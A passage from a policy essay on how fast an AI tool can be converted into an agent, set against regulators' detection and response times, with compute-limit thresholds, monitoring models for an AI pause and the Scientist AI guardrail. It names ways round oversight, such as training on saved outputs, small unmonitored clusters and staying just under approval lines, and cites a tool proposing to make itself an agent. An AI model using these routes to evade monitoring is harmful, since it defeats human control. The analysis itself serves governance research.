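| 1,500 | 140 | 38.9% |
| 4,200 | 390 | 41.8% |
| 7,400 | 690 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | 1,490 | 46.6% |

The first 400 examples added 9 points, and each doubling after that added about 2.5. The conversion would therefore take less than 40 GPU-hours if a regulator set the threshold at 33 percent, but more than 900 if the threshold were 45 percent. With the whole curve, readers can look up the conversion time for the threshold that matters to them.

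Extending the curve beyond the budget is less reliable. If each further doubling kept adding 2.5 points, the model would reach 50 percent after about 3,900 GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve that gradually flattens, which gives an estimate of 7,500 GPU-hours, or $15,000. Both curves fit the results reasonably well, but they differ by about a factor of two not far beyond the last measurement. Neither curve accounts for a better teacher. With GLM-4.6 as the teacher, the model reached 49.5 percent after about 25,000 examples, while the first curve predicts that it would need more than 35,000.

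Repeated training runs also give different scores, even with the same method and data. Shen and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.2 points, and recommend at least three runs. In a trial, this variation matters most when scores are near the threshold, because one run with an unusually high score could shorten the measured conversion time by weeks.

### Calibrating with a hidden ability

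If every team fails, examiners need to know whether Model T was hard to convert or the teams weren't good enough. They can find out by testing the teams on a second model that they know works well as an agent. They record this model's score, train it to act like a chatbot that fails at long tasks, and then give it to the teams without telling them its history.

Suppose the model originally scored 60 percent, dropped to 5 percent after the examiners hid its ability, and reached 49 percent after the best team worked on it. That team has recovered 44 of the 55 lost points, or 80 percent. If it then fails with Model T, the failure is informative, but if no team recovers much of the hidden ability, the examiners should treat failures with Model T as inconclusive.

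Letting the model try each task many times is another way to look for ability that is already present, and it takes fewer resources. Dominguez found that Qwen3-4B solved 4.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 25.1 percent when given 100 attempts at each. After fine-tuning on 400,000 recorded attempts, it solved 26.8 percent in one attempt. The training may have mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. A tool that sometimes succeeds in 100 attempts is probably closer to being an agent than its single-attempt score suggests.

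A team could do well on the calibration model and still be poor at building new abilities, because recovering an ability that training has suppressed may be much easier than teaching one that the model never had. Examiners could also give the teams a base model that other researchers have already converted, and check whether the teams can match the published result.

### Why a failed trial proves little

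A failed trial shows that particular teams didn't succeed within the budget using the methods they chose. Another team might have succeeded with a small change. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,200 examples that included the teacher's reasoning, it scored 41 percent. When they removed the reasoning from the examples and kept only the tool calls, it scored 23 percent, slightly worse than before training. A team that had tried only the examples without reasoning might have concluded that fine-tuning didn't work.

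Methods don't always transfer between models either. SWE-smith, an earlier collection of training examples, brought the older Qwen2.5-32B to 32.6 percent but Qwen3-32B to only 25.3 percent, barely above its starting score. A team can also test a well-trained model badly. Shen and colleagues found that small differences between the harness used in training and the one used afterwards could make their agent repeatedly check edits it had already made.

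PostTrainBench shows how much the result depends on the agent doing the work. With the same base models and the same ten hours, the best agent raised the function-calling score from 1.5 percent to 75.9 percent, while 6 of the 22 entries finished within a percentage point of the starting score. Even a good agent sometimes did badly. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 spent nearly six hours on a training run too large to finish, then had to start again with a tenth of the data.

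Testing more teams reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If five independent teams all fail, the chance that a sixth would succeed could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If ten fail, that limit falls to 26 percent. Both limits are too low if the teams have read the same papers and make the same mistakes.

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If one team converts Model T in 12 days, the conversion time for a team with those resources is at most 12 days, and a better method could shorten it. Regulators should therefore report a success as "12 days or less" and a failure as "not achieved by five teams in 30 days". Reporting the failure as "more than 30 days" would imply that the tool can't be converted sooner, when the experiment shows only that these five teams didn't manage it.

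### When a result expires

Qwen3-32B's weights haven't changed since its release, but turning it into a better agent now takes far less compute. In July 2025 Together AI used 9,216 GPU-hours to reach a score of 42.2 percent. By January 2026, Shen and colleagues' learning curve indicated that about 430 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth as many, would reach the same score. Fine-tuning on a larger collection of examples, described in Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, has since raised the same model's score to 59.4 percent.

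Much of the saving came from copying a good teacher. Shen and colleagues used GLM-4.5-Air, a capable agent that anyone could download. A tool's conversion time can therefore fall because another company releases a better model. The sample definition for Model T bans training on a stronger model's outputs, so a trial under that rule would not detect this. A regulator worried about real actors, who can use any teacher, should also run the trial without the ban.

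AI systems that help with the engineering are improving too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a combined score of 9.9 percent on PostTrainBench. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1 percent, and its successor scored 23.2 percent.

Regulators don't have to repeat the full trial every time a promising new method appears. If they keep the original weights, practice tasks and learning curves, they can give one team a week to try the method. If the team reaches an old score with half the GPU-hours, the published conversion time is out of date and a new trial is due.

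## Comparing conversion time with detection and response

The nuclear test carries over to AI with one word changed:

**conversion time > detection time + response time**

Whether a tool passes depends mostly on who holds its weights. A provider that hosts a model can often notice a conversion and stop it within hours. A regulator that learns of the work early enough can stop a licensed firm. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can reliably notice a conversion or stop it.

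Suppose the law requires a licence for agents above some level of ability, and someone without a licence starts converting a chatbot into such an agent. The next table uses two of the invented projects from earlier. One only adds a harness and takes two days. The other trains the model and takes 27 days with 64 chips, including 14 days of preparation at the start. Neither figure includes the final test. The detection and response times are also invented.

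| Case | Conversion | Detection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, harness only, software checks the logs | 2 days | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1.7 days to spare |
| Hosted model, harness only, staff read the logs weekly | 2 days | up to 7 days | 1 hour | up to 5 days late |
| Licensed firm, 64 chips, daily reports on chip use | 27 days | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days to spare |
| Licensed firm, 512 chips, daily reports on chip use | 19 days | 15 days | 10 days | 6 days late |
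| Licensed firm, 64 chips, inspection every 90 days | 27 days | up to 90 days | 10 days | up to 73 days late |
| Published weights, 64 chips | 27 days | possibly never | nobody can recall the copies | fails |

### Hosted models

Every step a hosted agent takes passes through the provider's computers, so software there can look for the pattern of a running harness and flag it within minutes.

The provider can also stop the agent after the conversion has succeeded by closing the account, which leaves the harness with no model to choose the next action. Bombing an enrichment plant, by contrast, does not destroy uranium that has already been moved elsewhere. If detection and response take five days longer than converting a hosted model, someone therefore has an unlicensed agent for five days. That might matter little if the agent books travel, but a great deal if it breaks into computer networks.

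Two things weaken this control. Many customers build agents legally, so the pattern alone doesn't prove a violation, and the provider has to know who is allowed to do what. Customers can also save the model's answers and use them to train another model, as several teams in the conversion experiments did with their teacher models, and closing the account doesn't undo that.

### Weights held by a licensed firm

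A firm that holds the weights can do all the work on its own machines. In the table, the regulator notices nothing for 14 days because preparation looks like ordinary software development. Training shows up in the chip reports on day 15, and a ten-day response starting then finishes just in time. With 512 chips, the same training takes five days, so the response finishes too late.

More frequent reports wouldn't help much, since the regulator still wouldn't see the preparation. Requiring permission before training starts is safer, because the regulator then has to catch only firms that don't ask. A harness-only conversion has no training to report, so the firm would also have to log how it uses the model.

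Firms are easier to deter than states because they have known premises, a licence to lose and employees who may report them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes could still work if a violator split its development among small clusters of chips. A firm that expects to be caught eventually may not start, even if the regulator couldn't stop it in time.

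Governments that don't trust each other need evidence sooner. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. He argues that discovering a run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips to supply evidence during training, and he wants a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance.

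Daley also describes how such monitoring can be self-defeating. Records of chip use may reveal a laboratory's methods or a country's military computing, so the inspected side restricts access to them. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more access. An AI inspector might help by reading the secret data and releasing only a conclusion that is safe to share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such a tool was one to four years away.

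### Published weights

Anyone can download published weights and convert the model in private. Even if a government discovered one conversion on the first day, it couldn't recall the other copies. The test therefore fails however long conversion takes, unless it is so slow or expensive that nobody attempts it.

The last reliable chance to respond is therefore before publication. A regulator could require a conversion trial first, then treat the tool as if it were already as capable an agent as the teams managed to make it. This would still underestimate the tool, because people will keep finding better methods after release. If another published model already works as an agent at that level, withholding this one would do little good.

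### What a compute limit buys

A limit on chips might seem to help, since training needs them and governments can count them. The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), like Barnett and Scher, and their draft would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. It has four main numbers:

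- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

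Someone could therefore legally keep 16 H100s unmonitored. The draft rates each H100 at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days, or two years, for the same job. That figure assumes 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, which let the chip do about twice as many operations. Because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, two years is the more suitable worst-case estimate.

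A conversion is much quicker. The reinforcement learning run described earlier used about 9,200 GPU-hours, so 16 chips could finish it in about 575 hours, or 24 days. The next table compares it with other jobs, assuming H100s and 40 percent utilization for each.

| Job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a harness | none | none | allowed |
| Fine-tuning, 960 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2½ days | allowed without approval |
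| Reinforcement learning, 9,200 GPU-hours | 1.3 × 10²² | 24 days | needs approval |
| Largest permitted further training | 10²³ | 6 months | needs approval |
| Largest permitted new training run | 10²⁴ | 5 years | needs approval |

The reinforcement learning run is just above the approval line. Chips often wait for test environments during this kind of training, and if their average utilization was below about 30 percent, the run wouldn't need approval.

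The limit thus delays a new model by years but a conversion by weeks at most. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), not conversions, and they would let people keep using existing models. They concede that nobody could prevent the use of models whose weights are already public, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. The numbers support them on large modifications, but turning a chatbot into a fairly good software agent takes only a small one.

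Small clusters are also hard to find. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too, but clusters with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. The reinforcement learning run used 64 chips. MIRI acknowledges that even the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a limit on memory makes it harder to link many small clusters into one large project, but a single cluster of 16 H100s would still be allowed.

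### A response window that shrinks during a pause

Compute limits are more useful when the worry is that a rival will develop a new, more powerful model. Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, focuses on this risk. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

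In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes its estimates in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Inspectors would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that secretly kept the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from self-improving AI. A tiny fraction of those hidden chips would be enough to convert a chatbot.

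Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing and relies on slowing down improvements in training methods. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has criticized this for building up "dry tinder", computing power that a government could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed. The reply in the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, a post from the project, is that new methods, unlike chips, leak to secret projects.

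Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on the tinder problem. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower needs longer than six months to catch up. When research speed is constant, the catch-up time is

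**T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ**

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If learning from the leader supplies about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. The full model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later. A monitoring system that took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even if neither country had broken the agreement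 in the meantime.

Gan then asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for monitoring. Each prefers a mutual pause (worth 2.5 in the model's units) to a mutual race (1.0), but would most like to get ahead by cheating undetected (3.2). Three steps lead to the result:

1. To deter cheating, inspectors need a certain chance of discovering it before the follower catches up. With these values, the rate of discovery per month must be at least 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months.
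2. Monitoring costs each country 27 units for each expected discovery per month. The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
3. The two limits meet when the catch-up time is 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

The dates depend heavily on the assumptions:

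| Change to the model | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | never |

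Gan says that the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence, and that the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, even though in its main case the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration and shouldn't be used to estimate how long a real agreement would last.

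An agreement can also be "supportable" without passing the test used for nuclear breakout. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating in time. The most monitoring that either country would pay for would raise that chance to 49 percent. The risk of being caught is enough to deter cheating, but even on the first day, a government couldn't be fairly sure of catching a cheat in time.

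The model is about rival countries developing more capable AI, not about converting tools. But a regulator of tools faces a similar problem, because a published chatbot's conversion time also shrinks even though its weights stay the same.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Five nuclear bombs need about five times as much uranium as one, and inspectors can weigh a state's stock and notice if some is missing. A team that has converted an AI model once can copy the result in minutes, so making a thousand agents takes only slightly longer than making one. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so a check for missing material would not reveal the theft.

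Enrichment with the same feed, product and tails takes the same number of SWU in any year, because physics determines the work required. By contrast, training to the same result takes less work as methods improve. Enriched uranium doesn't help build centrifuges, but AI can also speed up its own conversion by writing the harness or running the training.

Supporters of compute limits have three reasonable replies. First, chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Second, even a thousand copies of an agent need chips to run on. Third, a large training run is a visible industrial event, so Daley considers computing power useful to monitor for now, though not permanently, because models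 can gain abilities by reasoning longer without more training.

The second reply, that providers can log access to the models they host, is convincing as long as the weights stay with the providers. The third is that governments can tighten a limit as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require approval from the United States and China.

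Lowering the chip limit works better against new models than against conversions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, the five-year training run would take 20 months after one year of progress and less than seven months after two. To keep it at five years, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after the first year, and to fewer than two after the second. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, some aimed at secret projects.

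A tighter limit on chips is already an unworkable way to slow the conversion. Fine-tuning can now match the 9,200-hour result with about 430 GPU-hours, which 16 chips can do in 27 hours instead of 24 days. Restoring the 24 days would mean limiting people to less than one H100.

### Making conversion slower

Withholding the weights is the most effective measure because it lets the provider see the conversion and stop it, although it doesn't slow the engineering. But independent researchers then can't study the model, and users have to trust the provider with their data. The provider also has to protect the weights from theft, because a stolen model is as hard to control as a published one.

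Limiting chips helps only when a conversion needs a lot of training, so it doesn't slow someone who needs only a harness. The 20,000 GPU-hour project in the table at the start takes 27 days with 64 chips and 66 days with 16. Those 39 extra days could give a regulator that knows about the project enough time to respond.

A developer could also train the tool narrowly, leaving out computer code, practice using tools and anything else it doesn't need. The experiments with the pre-1931 model and with ordinary base models give this idea only limited support, and nobody has tested a truly narrow system. Such a system may be much harder to convert than a general chatbot, but it would be much less useful.

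A more ambitious idea is to build a capable general system that has no goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system of this kind, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without acting in the world or trying to please anyone. They expect that people may build agents anyway, so they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

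This design might prevent a model from developing goals of its own, but a user could still supply one. A short program could have the model predict which of several actions was most likely to achieve the user's goal, carry out that action, give the model the result and repeat. More accurate predictions might make the resulting agent more capable. Scientist AI could therefore be much safer than an agent while its developer controlled it, but still have a conversion time of an afternoon if someone else did. The developer would have good reason to keep the model on its own servers and refuse such queries.

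People would also have strong reasons to convert a tool into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents outperform tools for two reasons. First, having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so companies will remove that person when they can. Second, a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations learns more than one that waits to be given them. The first point is hard to dispute for routine work, but it is weaker where mistakes are serious or the law requires human approval. Neither point makes a particular tool easier to convert, but demand for agents funds the harnesses and training methods that do.

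Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools Want to Become Agents* (2014) that a very capable tool, asked for the best plan to achieve a goal, may propose turning itself into an agent with that goal, even if the plan doesn't describe it that way. This is because a good plan uses the person's most effective resources, including the tool itself. The argument applies only to tools that search freely among plans for changing the world, so a developer could avoid the problem by restricting the questions or the plans. A person also still has to carry out the plan.

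That last safeguard is weaker than it looks. Armstrong pointed out that people might consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so reliably, that it would in effect be an agent already. They would be acting on its output in place of the harness. The chip reports would show no training run, and an inspector who read the software would still find only a tool.
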